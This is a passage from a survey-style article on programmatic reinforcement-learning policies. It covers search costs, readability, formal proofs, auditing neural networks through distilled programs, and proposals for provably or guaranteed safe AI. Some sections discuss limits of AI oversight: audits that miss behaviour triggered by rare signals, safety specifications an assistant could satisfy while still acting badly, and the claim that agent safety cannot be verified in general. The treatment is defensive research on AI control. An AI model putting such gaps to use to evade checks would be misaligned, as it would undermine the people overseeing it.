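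The sketch assumes that a person already knows the outline of a solution. If the outline is wrong, or the blanks are too small to hold a good answer, more testing won't help. Verma and colleagues thought some knowledge of this kind was necessary in practice, and their search on the racing task ran out of time without the sketch.

*Program Machine Policy* (2023) similarly divides long tasks, searching for several short programs and then joining them with a state machine that selects which program runs next. The total search effort is then the sum of the effort for each program rather than the product, provided that each short program earns some reward on its own.

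Each test takes less compute with a neural oracle, because comparing a program's actions with a network's recorded actions needs no simulation. The oracle does not reduce the number of possible programs. This approach assumes that someone can train a good network and that a short program can imitate it.

Hill climbing assumes that a chain of small improvements leads to a good program. When a climb gets stuck, the search starts again, so

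expected tests = average tests per climb ÷ chance that a climb succeeds.

If a climb takes ten steps and tests 250 variants at each step, and one climb in a hundred succeeds, the search needs about 250,000 tests. The chance of success can fall sharply on harder tasks. Carvalho and colleagues started 10,000 climbs on each Karel task and found that few scored above 0.5 on DoorKey or Snake.

A language model starts the search from programs that resemble code people have written. Liu and colleagues argue that people care about only a small part of the program space, and that a model trained on human text can avoid the rest. This assumes that the solution resembles something in the training data. When it doesn't, the model's bias toward familiar code may steer the search away from it.

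### Twenty minutes per game

In *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared blind search with a coding agent under the same time limit. They built 14 small games, including pathfinding, dodgeball and football, in which a character moves freely instead of from cell to cell. Every policy had to be written in the same small language, whose main sensor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in a given direction.

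The blind search used bottom-up enumeration, which builds the shortest expressions first, combines them into longer ones and tests every complete policy. To save time, it discards expressions that match "antipatterns", which are mostly redundant forms, such as "if not B then X else Y", which does the same as "if B then Y else X". Discarding a short expression also removes every longer expression that would have contained it.

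The coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, wrote and tested complete policies. In the combined method, which Gumin and colleagues call agentic sketching, Codex wrote a policy with one blank, and the enumerator tried filling it with every expression up to a chosen size. Codex then kept the best result or tried another sketch.

Each method had 20 minutes per game. The table shows average scores relative to blind search and the range of maximum program sizes (in symbols) across the games.

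| Method | Score | Policies tested per game | Program size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.76 | 539 | 25–163 |
| Bottom-up search | 1.00 | 1,990,000 | 10–30 |
| Agentic sketching | 1.23 | 171,000 | 27–111 for the sketch, 9–36 for the blank |

Blind search beat the coding agent, Codex, on 11 of the 14 games and lost only on Pathfinding, although it ran on a laptop without a language model. In ButtonCheese, pressing a button makes cheese appear for a mouse to collect. The search found a policy that circles the button until the map is full of cheese and only then collects it. Codex missed this strategy. When the researchers later showed Codex winning policies it had missed, it usually explained that it had viewed the task too narrowly and explored too little.

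The sizes in the table show why the combination worked. On its own, the enumerator never got beyond 30 symbols, which is consistent with the counting argument. Codex could write 163 symbols at once but could test only a few hundred programs. With a sketch, the enumerator searched only the blank, while the whole policy could be much longer. Agentic sketching beat blind search on 12 games and lost only on Dodgeball, even though it spent 91 percent of its time waiting for the language model. Blind search improved fastest in the first minutes, then slowed and fell behind.

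The language gave the enumerator some advantages. Its only numerical constant is 2.5, so there were no thresholds to tune, and people wrote the antipatterns. Codex also had to write in an unfamiliar language, which had caused trouble for GPT-4 in Karel. Blind search would probably do worse against a coding agent that writes Python.

PPO trained for 100 million frames per game, which took 140 minutes on average. Its average score was higher than that of any program method, mostly because of very high scores on ButtonCats and Chase, but agentic sketching scored higher than PPO on ten games and lower on three. Each score is from the policy's worst level, and the program searches optimized that score directly. In ButtonCats, the programs also found PPO's strategy of circling a button and pressing it, but their language did not let them press it as often, so part of PPO's lead there comes from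 the limits of that language.

### Fresh starts or further revisions

A developer with a limited number of model calls can ask for many independent programs or keep revising one. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in a simulated steel mill that squeezes a hot slab thinner over up to 25 passes. Before each pass, the policy chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

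In each iteration, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed three strategies, chose one, wrote it in Python and received detailed results from eight test jobs. Its prompt included the simulator's source code and advice on rolling steel. The researchers made 52 separate runs totaling 730 iterations. They then used the results to estimate how well other ways of dividing a budget would have worked.

Spending a budget of 40 iterations on 40 independent first attempts would reach an expected best reward of 36.4, less than the 41.0 of a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand. Dividing the same budget into runs of 10 or 20 iterations would reach about 45.4. Runs of 30 did worse for the same total, and the difference between one run of 20 and two runs of 10 was too small to measure. The estimates for long runs come partly from runs the researchers extended because they were going well, but the conclusion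 also held for the runs that reached their planned length.

Both revising and restarting contributed. In a separate series of 15 runs, a revision produced the best program in 14. In the other, the first working program scored 50.0 and no revision improved on it. Half of the original 52 runs found their best program by the fourth iteration. The median in the Atari runs of Ahmed and colleagues was similar, at the fifth episode.

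Siboni and colleagues also estimated how many iterations it takes to reach a given reward if the developer restarts at the best interval:

| Target reward | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected iterations | 6.2 | 12.4 | 20.2 | 40.5 | 76.0 |

The amount of search needed roughly doubles with every five-point increase in score. The best program scored 55.5 and appeared only once in 730 iterations, so the last few points may have been even harder to gain. The table covers one task and one language model, and it shows how search grows with score, not with task complexity.

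Gemini's knowledge helped it find a decent program quickly but then made it hard to find an unusual one. It often returned to the same textbook approach to rolling steel. When a run stopped improving, Gemini received a prompt to try something fundamentally different, but in one run of 30 iterations, three of the four resulting programs failed badly, with rewards between −80 and −89.

### The costs side by side

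The next table brings together cases from this and earlier comparisons. A dash means that the figure is not available.

| Study | Task and method | Program size | Programs tested or model calls | Environment steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues | Karel DoorKey, hill climbing | up to 45 symbols | 1 million programs | about 1.6 billion | 0.84 out of 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Karel DoorKey, GPT-4 drafts and hill climbing | – | about 500,000 programs | about 1.6 billion | solved |
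| Gumin and colleagues | 14 games, bottom-up search | 10–30 symbols | 1.99 million programs per game | about 7.7 billion per game | relative score 1.00 |
| Gumin and colleagues | 14 games, coding agent | 25–163 symbols | 539 programs per game | at least 1.9 million per game | relative score 0.76 |
| Siboni and colleagues | Steel mill, language-model revisions | – | 730 iterations | at most 146,000 | 55.5 (hand-written: 41.0) |
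| Guo and colleagues | LunarLander, language-model evolution | 59 lines | about 200 calls | about 1 million | 143.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LunarLander, Codex | – | – | 20,316 to reach 211 | 289.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | BipedalWalker, Codex | – | – | 529,773 to reach 171 | 295.6 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Pong, language-model revisions | – | 20 calls | about 80,000 | +18 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Flappy Bird, language-model revisions | – | 20 calls | 21,419 | survived to the limit |

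Some of the step counts are estimates, based on the assumption that each Karel episode took 100 steps and that every test in the 14 games ran for a full minute of play, or 3,600 steps.

These measures of search effort can't be added together because there is no fixed way to convert between their units. One Karel test covers 16 or 32 episodes, while Gumin and colleagues' search averaged 1.07 episodes per policy because it rejected most policies after a single level. An iteration in the steel mill took about 80 seconds and 190,000 input tokens. In that time, the laptop in the game study could test more than 130,000 policies.

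The cheapest method also depends on where the program runs. A physical machine can't play faster than real time. If each test took one minute, the blind search would take about four years per game, and the coding agent's 539 tests would take nine hours. Guo and colleagues make the same point about LunarLander, where simulated steps cost almost nothing and language-model calls account for most of the cost. With a real robot, the steps would cost more than the calls, and a developer should be willing to pay for many more calls to avoid a few crashes.

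*EvoPolicyGym* (2026) gives every coding agent the same number of episodes and lets it decide how many to use on each version of its policy. This makes the agents' use of practice comparable, but it does not account for the tokens they use.

None of the figures include the cost of training the language model. PPO starts each new game from scratch, while Codex has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code. A developer can reasonably ignore that cost, because the model already exists and the price of each call covers only a tiny share of it, but it matters for claims about learning efficiency. Twenty calls may be enough for Pong partly because the model's training already covered paddles, balls and velocity. The table also omits human work, including the design of Karel's language, the antipatterns and the advice about steel.

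### Did language models remove the exponential growth?

For familiar tasks, language models have nearly eliminated the search. In the particle task Spread with three agents, Zhang and colleagues' programs reached the target after 2,500 environment steps. Episodes in these tasks usually last 25 steps, so the 100-episode validation test accounts for all 2,500. Codex's programs apparently passed it in all three sessions without any earlier steps in the environment. Writing a longer program of a familiar kind mostly just takes more tokens, roughly in proportion to its length.

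On LunarLander, the best program Guo and colleagues found with GPT-4o averaged 143.6 after about a million steps. Codex, with a much newer model, passed 211 after about 20,000. This comparison is an imperfect measure of progress, because the two studies used different versions of the task and Codex may have started from the landing controller in the simulator's source code instead of searching for one.

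The amount of search rises again when a model can't guess the solution. Codex needed more than 200 times as many steps on BipedalWalker as on Spread, though BipedalWalker's episodes are also much longer. GPT-4's revisions of its DoorKey programs mostly stopped helping after two rounds, and hill climbing had to finish the search. In StarCraft, an untested revision for 27m_vs_30m lost every battle. In the game study, 20 minutes of Codex helped less than 20 minutes of blind search, and using both gave the best results.

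These results fit the view that language models moved the point at which exponential growth becomes a problem but did not eliminate the growth. The difficulty of the search seems to depend on how much of a program has to be right before the return improves. A model can write a long familiar part in one attempt, so the search only has to find the shorter unfamiliar part. If that part is still twenty symbols long and does not improve the return until it is complete, the original counting argument applies to it.

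The evidence is indirect, because no study of policies appears to plot search cost against the length of the required program or the number of steps in the task. The closest example is from ordinary program synthesis, where *Program Synthesis Through Reinforcement Learning Guided Tree Search* (2018) measured success on programs of 3 to 10 lines. A search that made random edits did only slightly worse on longer programs, if at all. Some of the test programs could be built by choosing the best next line each time. With five choices per line, such a program needs only 100 tests to reach 20 lines, instead of 5²⁰. The result shows that length alone does not make a search require much computation, but ten lines are too few to show what happens on harder tasks.

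Longer tasks don't always need longer programs. The loop that solves a small Karel maze also solves one with 10,000 cells. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) proves upper bounds on the size of the best programs for a class of grid worlds, and describes earlier theory of this kind as almost nonexistent.

A direct test would need tasks whose shortest solutions grow by known amounts. Researchers could build Karel worlds with one, two, four and eight locked rooms, each requiring a different rule, and reward the robot only for opening the last door. They could record the tokens and environment steps each method needs to succeed, then repeat the test with a reward for every door. If the tokens and steps needed multiplied with each added room when only the last door was rewarded, but rose steadily when every door was, the search needed would still grow exponentially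 without intermediate rewards.

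## What people can read, check and audit in these programs

The main reason to search for a program is that people could read it, but a successful search can still return one that nobody can follow. Some programs that perform as well as neural networks are a few lines long, and some run to hundreds of lines. In others, the code is short, but a file of fitted numbers determines almost all of the behavior.

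### Three programs, from a short rule to a table of numbers

The slow but simple acceleration program that Verma and colleagues found for the Aalborg track in 2018 has two branches and six different constants. A reader can predict how the car will drive and how an edit would change that. For example, raising both targets would make the car faster on the straights but also in the bends, where it might run off the road.

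One of Codex's StarCraft programs is harder to read but much more competitive. It controls every unit on the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where three Stalkers and five Zealots face three Stalkers and six Zealots, and it won all 100 of its validation battles. Zhang and colleagues print its rule for Stalkers, which works like this in simplified notation:

```
danger = distance to the nearest visible enemy Zealot
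if danger < 2.8:                                     retreat
else if danger < 5.7 and steps_since_last_shot < 4:  retreat
else if enemy_in_range:                              shoot
else:                                                approach the nearest enemy
```

This is kiting again, but the Stalker keeps a greater distance just after a shot. A reader can find a weakness in the rule. The Stalker never shoots while a Zealot is within 2.8 units, even if trapped.

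These few lines come from a program of nearly 200 lines. The full program carries 15 variables from one step to the next, including the remembered positions of enemies that are out of sight. To choose where to retreat, it adds up a push away from each visible enemy, and an enemy 2 units away counts twice as much as one 4 units away. It then adjusts for crowding and for directions where the unit has become stuck. It also contains code for three other maps and selects the relevant parts by the length of the input. The rules for marines can never run on this map, but a reader has to work that out. The inputs have numbers instead of names, so the program identifies an enemy as a Zealot by checking whether "r[6] > .5". A programmer with the simulator's documentation could probably understand all of this, but not quickly.

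The HalfCheetah program that Codex wrote from 1 percent of the recorded data is different. It is the kernel ridge regression described earlier, which compares the robot's present state with recorded ones. In outline, any policy of this type looks like this:

```
for each stored state i:
    similarity[i] = kernel(current_state, stored_state[i])
for each motor j:
    torque[j] = sum over i of coefficient[i][j] * similarity[i]
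```

The kernel is a Matérn kernel, a standard function that equals 1 for identical states and falls toward 0 as they become less alike. Anyone who can program can follow these lines, but they would be the same whether the robot runs, hops or falls over, because only the stored numbers would differ. The data contain 10,000 recorded steps, each with 17 sensor readings. If the program keeps every step, as the standard method does, it stores 170,000 readings and 60,000 coefficients for the six motors.

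An explanation would let a reader predict what the robot does in a new situation without running the program, or find the part responsible for a bad habit. In the racing program, one constant sets the engine speed. In the regression, no single number controls how far the robot leans or when it lifts a foot, so a developer can't change its gait by editing one. The program can list the recorded moments that contributed most to a torque, which may help explain a single decision but doesn't give a general rule. A neural network is also a short program followed by a long list of numbers. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) makes this point by describing networks as programs in a language for adding layers and nodes.

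| Program | Size | What a reader can predict | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, acceleration | 2 branches, 6 constants | nearly everything | much slower than the network |
| StarCraft, one unit | nearly 200 lines, 15 remembered variables | when a Stalker retreats, less easily where it goes | won every validation battle |
| HalfCheetah | a few lines, up to 230,000 stored numbers | very little without running it | about equal to the recordings it copied |

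The StarCraft program is the strongest of the three and at least partly readable, so readability and performance do not simply trade off. Unlike the torques of a running robot, its task breaks down into conditions people already have words for, such as "too close" and "just fired".

For fitted policies, the most informative document may be the record of how the developer chose the data. Zhang and colleagues describe two programs that Codex wrote from the same recordings of Hopper, a one-legged robot. The first program, which scored 45.8, used 48,000 reference states from recordings that lasted at least 400 steps and had high average rewards. The second, which scored 12.5, used 24,000 states chosen partly for broad coverage and partly for good results over the next 100 steps or fewer. The programs also differed in other ways, so the choice of data may not explain the whole gap. Still, an auditor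 could question that choice much more easily than thousands of stored states.

### Measuring readability with and without readers

Bashir and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers usually printed a few programs and declared them interpretable. They proposed a test that uses GPT-4 in place of human readers:

1. One copy of GPT-4 receives a program and a description of its language, and explains the program to someone who does not code. The explanation may include numbers but may not go line by line.
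2. Another copy checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the first copy writes a new one.
3. A third copy receives only the explanation and the description of the language, and tries five times to rebuild the program.
4. The researchers compare the behavior of each attempt with the original and keep the best match.

For a set of n programs, the score is

score = (1/n) Σ B(p, rebuild(explain(p))),

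where B is 1 if the original program p and the rebuilt one behave identically and 0 if they have nothing in common. The ban on line-by-line explanations is essential. Without it, GPT-4 could recite the weights of a neural network and earn a perfect score for a program that nobody understands.

The researchers first tried ten small C programs, such as one that computes factorials. GPT-4 rebuilt all ten ordinary versions and none of the obfuscated ones, which came from a contest for unreadable code. They then tested policies for MicroRTS, a simple real-time strategy game, and added lines that had no effect on behavior. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same action as the original.

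| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by search | 0.94 | 0.87 (10 lines) | 0.73 (23 lines) |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 (38 lines) | 0.85 (71 lines) |

A different policy picked at random from the same search also matched the original's actions 73 percent of the time. By this measure, 23 useless lines were enough to make the explanations worthless. Programs like the StarCraft one, which has unused rules for marines, may have the same problem.

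One of the printed examples suggests that the score also rewards lucky guesses. The original policy trains Worker units in the direction "Up" and Light units to the "Left". The explanation mentions neither direction, yet the rebuilt policy contains both. GPT-4 may have picked them up from the description of the language, or the best of five attempts may have matched by chance. The explanation also omits that Workers have first claim on resources, and the rebuilt policy does not give them priority. This makes no difference at the start of a match, when the player can build only Workers, but the two policies could spend their resources differently if the enemy killed the Workers later.

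Bashir and colleagues call studies with human users the gold standard and warn that GPT-4 may know more about strategy games than the people who need to read the policies. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that user studies have found some types of policy more interpretable than others. They also note that such studies are expensive and that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability, so a study's findings depend on the definition it uses. Their own method distills expert networks into small programs and evaluates those without human readers. No type of policy offered the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task, so the best choice, whether decision trees or another type, depends on the task.

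Trivedi and colleagues came closer to the practical question in their Karel experiments by asking non-experts to edit programs and measuring the improvement in reward. A successful edit is good evidence that the reader understood part of the program. But safety also depends on whether readers notice faults that nobody has told them about, which improving a low score does not test.

### What the proofs cover

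A computer can check a property of a program even when people find the program hard to read. In 2018, Verma and colleagues proved that their program's acceleration command changes smoothly. If the engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total over the last six steps, two successive commands differ by less than 0.49.

The program is simple enough to confirm this by hand. Through the three terms of the PID rule, a change of 0.006 in the reading moves the command by at most

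(3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) × 0.006 ≈ 0.32.

The car may also cross the line between the two branches, which changes the target by 0.04. The proportional term then contributes up to 3.97 × 0.04 and the sum over five readings contributes up to 5 × 0.01 × 0.04, which together come to about 0.16. The total is 0.48, just under the proven limit.

The smoothness guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It still allows the program to move TORCS's gas pedal, which runs from 0 to 1, by almost half its range in a single 20-millisecond step. The condition is also so strict that the guarantee no longer applies if engine speed rises by only 0.001 at every step, because that adds up to 0.006 over six steps.

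The proofs of output limits have a similar weakness. The researchers conceded that the limits on acceleration, about 54 in either direction, were of little use because TORCS clips commands. The steering limit is also loose, at 101.08 in either direction, while the simulator's range is −1 to 1. The limits are this wide because the proof allows sensor readings to jump anywhere within their normal ranges from one step to the next. If the engine-speed reading fell from 1 to 0 in one step, the last PID term alone would add 48.79. A real engine could not slow down that much in a 20-millisecond step, but the proof does not model the engine.

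A developer could prove tighter limits by assuming that readings change slowly, but a faulty sensor can break that assumption. Neither proof covers the missing readings that the program received in the experiment where sensors failed at random.

Verma and colleagues checked the 2019 program with Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. A property is proved if the solver shows that no counterexample exists. Here, a counterexample would be a set of readings that change by less than 0.003 in total but make successive acceleration commands differ by 0.63 or more. Z3 showed in 0.49 seconds that there is none. If this program's PID rule also sums five readings, the hand calculation gives a maximum difference of about 0.39, so a stricter limit would have passed too. Z3 checks only the limit it is given and does not search for the strictest one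 that holds.

None of these proofs shows that the car stays on the road. Similarly, a reader of the StarCraft program can verify that a Stalker never shoots while a visible Zealot is within 2.8 units, but not that this rule wins battles.

A proof also doesn't require a readable program. In the regression outlined above, every similarity lies between 0 and 1, so no torque can exceed the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Someone can compute this limit on the robot's commands without knowing how the robot moves.

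### Auditing a network through a program

When a program is too slow or too weak to act, developers can keep the network in control and use the program to study it. VIPER, the 2018 method by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama that produced the copied decision trees in the racing comparison, can serve this purpose. Such methods generally record the network's actions in many situations, look for the yes-or-no test that best separates situations with different actions, and then split each group again in the same way. Like NDPS, they can also add the situations that the tree itself reaches to the data and fit a new tree.

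With discrete actions, the usual measure of how well the tree matches the network is

fidelity = situations where both choose the same action ÷ situations tested.

With continuous commands, researchers average the distance between the two commands instead. Both measures depend on which situations they test. If a tree copies a neural thermostat and the two agree in all of 10,000 independently chosen situations, the true rate of disagreement is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95 percent confidence. A thermostat that makes 1,440 decisions a day could still disagree with its copy about three times a week. Consecutive minutes also tend to be very similar, so 10,000 recorded minutes provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent situations.

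This calculation applies only to situations like those in the test. If every recorded temperature was between 15 and 24 degrees, the tree's last branch might be "21 or above: heater off". That branch also covers 45 degrees, which a broken sensor might report, so the tree turns the heater off. The network was not trained on readings of 45 degrees, and its output there could be half power. An auditor who read only the tree would conclude that the heater is safe when the sensor breaks. The audit would also miss a network's bad behavior if only a rare signal triggered it and that signal never appeared in the recordings.

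A program that closely matches behavior in recorded situations can still behave differently over time, because small errors lead to new situations. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Codex fitted a program to recordings of the walking robot Walker2d. The chosen program's prediction error was 15 percent lower than a simpler version's in the states that had led to high rewards. When it controlled the robot, it scored 3.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, and the robot ended behind its starting point in at least 67 of 100 episodes.

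A program used to audit a neural network should reproduce the network's failures as well as its successes. On each of the five tracks in the 2019 racing results, VIPER's trees crashed in exactly the same share of runs as the networks. This match is encouraging for auditing, even though crashing is a defect in a driver. The evidence is limited, because equal crash rates do not show that a tree and its network crash at the same bend and for the same reason.

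A larger tree can follow the network more closely, but it takes longer to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that eases this trade-off with oblique tests, which combine several inputs. In Pong, a single oblique test could check whether the ball is more than 4 pixels below the paddle, while a tree that tests one position at a time would need many conditions to approximate the same rule. The paper reports that its programs match the networks they copy and that people can explain and edit them. Bashir and colleagues agree that such trees are probably readable when they are small and have few inputs, but doubt that deep trees with many inputs are.

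What an auditor can conclude from a distilled program depends on what they find in it. A suspicious branch tells them which situation to try on the network itself, and if the network does the same thing, they have found a real fault. A clean program does not clear the network. To transfer a proof, they would also have to show that the network's command N(s) stays within some distance ε of the program's command P(s) in every relevant situation s. Then

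P(s) ≤ b implies N(s) ≤ b + ε.

Checking the distance between the program's and the network's commands in every situation means verifying the network, which distillation was supposed to avoid. Developers can instead compare the two commands while the network runs and raise an alarm when they differ too much. This catches disagreements in situations that nobody recorded, but only when they occur.

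### Recovering hidden programs from behavior

*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio et al., 2026) tested how well language models can reconstruct a hidden policy from watching it play. The 75 hidden policies are programs that other language models wrote for five competitive games, including poker and the grid game BattleSnake. The most elaborate have roughly 500 lines. In each of five rounds, a model watched the hidden policy play 20 games and revised its reconstruction. The model could also write up to five opponents per round to provoke informative behavior.

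The researchers then gave both programs the same situations, measured the average distance D between their actions, and calculated

share recovered = 1 − (best D in any round ÷ D of a simple starting program).

If the starting program's distance is 0.40 and the best reconstruction's is 0.10, the share recovered is 75 percent. Near misses get partial credit, so betting 90 chips instead of 100 is much closer than folding.

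The twelve models recovered between 34 percent (GPT-oss-120b) and 72 percent (GPT-5) on average. No model achieved complete recovery (at least 99 percent) on more than 7 of the 75 policies. GPT-5.5 did much better when it used the coding tool Codex and reasoned for longer, which reduced its average distance from 0.15 to 0.08.

Longer programs were not always harder to recover. Gemma 4 31B recovered 66 percent in BattleSnake, where the typical hidden program has 234 lines, but only 31 percent in RobotRumble, where the typical one has 74 lines. The games differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length, but it suggests that line count is a poor measure of how hard a policy is to understand from the outside.

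The task in RevengeBench is easier than auditing a neural network in one way, because every hidden policy is a program and so an exact copy exists, whereas there may be no short program that matches a given network. It is harder in another, because the models could reach a situation only by playing toward it, while an auditor with access to a network can feed it any input. Letting the models write opponents lowered GPT-5's average distance only from 0.16 to 0.15, although it lowered DeepSeek v4 Pro's from 0.26 to 0.20.

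Rahmani and colleagues also list limits that matter for safety. The hidden policies never adapt or conceal their strategy, and the measure covers only situations that came up in play. Different programs can behave alike in all of those, so even a perfect score does not prove that a model found the right program. The recovery scores also do not measure whether people can read the recovered program or would notice a dangerous rule in it.

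A further experiment tested more directly how much access to source code helps. Five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the hidden policies, first knowing only the rules of the game, then with a reconstructed program as well, and then with the policy's true source code. For every model, the reconstruction raised the win rate and the true source raised it further. An imperfect copy is therefore useful for predicting an opponent, but the models exploited a policy's weaknesses more effectively when they could read its actual code. Weaker models gained the most, because stronger ones often found a winning strategy through play alone.

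## Could programs govern general-purpose agents?

Every program described so far does one kind of job, such as driving a race car or playing Minesweeper, but a general-purpose agent has to handle whatever people ask. Some researchers want programs that can be read or formally verified to replace networks wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Others accept that networks perform better and would use programs to audit them. A newer approach has a capable model write a separate program for each task, so that the program acts instead of the model.

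We can compare these proposals using two invented systems. A warehouse controller moves 50 robots along fixed aisles, based on their positions and battery levels and a list of orders. An office assistant reads email, searches files, runs code and responds to requests such as "sort out the problem with our Berlin supplier".

### Replacing the network

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that decisions with serious consequences should come from models people can read, and that explaining a black box afterward is no substitute. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, this list of rules was about as accurate:

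```
if age is 18-20 and sex is male:                     predict arrest
else if age is 21-23 and there are 2-3 prior offenses: predict arrest
else if there are more than 3 prior offenses:        predict arrest
else:                                                predict no arrest
```

A short list is also less likely to contain clerical errors. If people mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one error, compared with 3 percent for a form with three entries.

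An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimizing

share of cases predicted wrongly + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS finished in under a minute and proved that no other rule list scores better, so there is no search gap on its training data.

Rudin says that complex models rarely do much better than simple ones when the inputs are structured and meaningful, such as age and number of offenses. The warehouse controller has such inputs. But her examples are single predictions, and a controller's choices affect the situations it faces later. The MuJoCo robots also had meaningful inputs, such as joint angles, yet short programs controlled them far worse than networks did.

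In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) apply a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. They expect powerful systems to consist of "proof-carrying code", which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. Special hardware would check the proof and block any code without one. AI would discover the algorithms and write the code and proofs, while people would keep control of the specification.

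They think this need not reduce performance. Networks are easier to train than programs, but a trained network is just one way to carry out a computation. "The black box helps for learning, not for execution," they write. The hard part is finding code that works equally well and is simple enough to prove things about.

### Getting the program out of the network

A team that included Tegmark tried to automate this conversion. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present a method called MIPS, which works in four steps:

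1. Train recurrent networks of different sizes on a task and keep the smallest one that solves it perfectly.
2. Simplify the network's weights without making it less accurate.
3. Record the network's internal states as it runs, group nearly identical ones into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Search for short formulas that turn one label into the next, and write them out in Python.

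When a network learned to add binary numbers, its internal states formed four clusters. These stood for the four combinations of two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS turned them into this rule, which runs once for each pair of digits x and y:

```
digit = carry XOR x XOR y
carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, else 0
```

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If x and y are both 1 and there is no incoming carry, the digit is 0 and the program carries 1, as when adding by hand. The researchers then used Dafny, a tool for proving properties of code, to show that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones not in the tests.

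MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of which involved short lists of bits or whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 by writing programs from examples. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. Current language models would probably solve many more. The researchers had dropped every task that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so in each of MIPS's 30 failures, a network had a working solution that MIPS could not extract. One of these tasks was to report the largest number so far, which a programmer could write in one line. Some extractions failed because the network stored information in continuous values instead of clean clusters.

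The largest of these networks had an internal state of 81 numbers. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to future work. The result shows that automatic extraction is possible but gives little reason to expect it to work on an office assistant.

An assistant's ability also depends on broad knowledge that nobody has written as a short program. When the Berlin supplier writes that it "may need to review its priorities", the assistant has to recognize a polite threat to stop deliveries. Recognizing fallen boxes in the warehouse's camera images poses a similar problem. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that an AI might need AGI-level ability to turn all its knowledge into code, and by then the method could be too late. They suggest giving the job to another AI that can inspect the first one's weights.

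They also don't require people to read the resulting program. A program containing everything an assistant knows would be far too long to read, but a checker could still verify its proof. How useful the proof is would depend on what the specification requires.

### What a proof needs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a later paper whose 17 authors include both Tegmark and Omohundro, treats replacing networks as just one option. It calls for a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The system itself can remain an unreadable network.

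For example, suppose the warehouse's specification is that a moving robot never touches a person. Robots travel at up to 2 meters per second, can slow down by at least 1 meter per second every second, and check their sensors ten times a second. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model can allow for a range of human behavior instead of predicting it, so the warehouse's model lets people walk in any direction at up to 1.5 meters per second.

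A robot at full speed needs 2 seconds and 2 meters to stop, and in that time a person can walk 3 meters toward it. The robot may also notice the person a tenth of a second late, in which time the two can come 0.35 meters closer. That makes 5.35 meters, so this rule meets the specification:

```
if nearest_person < 5.4 meters: brake, or stay still
```

The proof doesn't depend on how the robot's route is chosen, so a network can plan the routes as long as this rule can override it. But the rule will often make robots stand still in busy aisles. Lowering their top speed to 1 meter per second reduces the clearance they need to 2.25 meters, but makes every delivery take longer. A network that predicts where people are going could keep the robots moving, but a proof of its safety would depend on those predictions.

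The proof also assumes that the sensors see everyone. A person who steps out from behind a shelf 3 meters away breaks that assumption. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

An eight-hour shift contains 288,000 sensor checks. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each check, the probability that the guarantee holds for the whole shift is only about 75 percent.

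Even writing the specification is hard for the office assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues say that engineers routinely write specifications for controllers, but that this gets harder as a system's work becomes more open-ended. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could prove that the assistant never makes a payment above $500 without approval, but it could still make fifty payments of $499 or insult the supplier.

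*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove a real-world AGI safe, partly because a revision of physics could make the proof irrelevant. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out dangerous, complicated plans would need to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that people could build or check one.

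Safety is also hard to verify in agents that run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs some program, waits for it to finish and then runs a forbidden one. The agent is safe only if the first program never finishes. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it will finish, so none can tell for every such agent whether it is safe.

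Real agents have limited memory and time, which makes the question answerable in principle. However, a verifier that can only run the agent may have to try

(B + 1)ᴸ + L − 1

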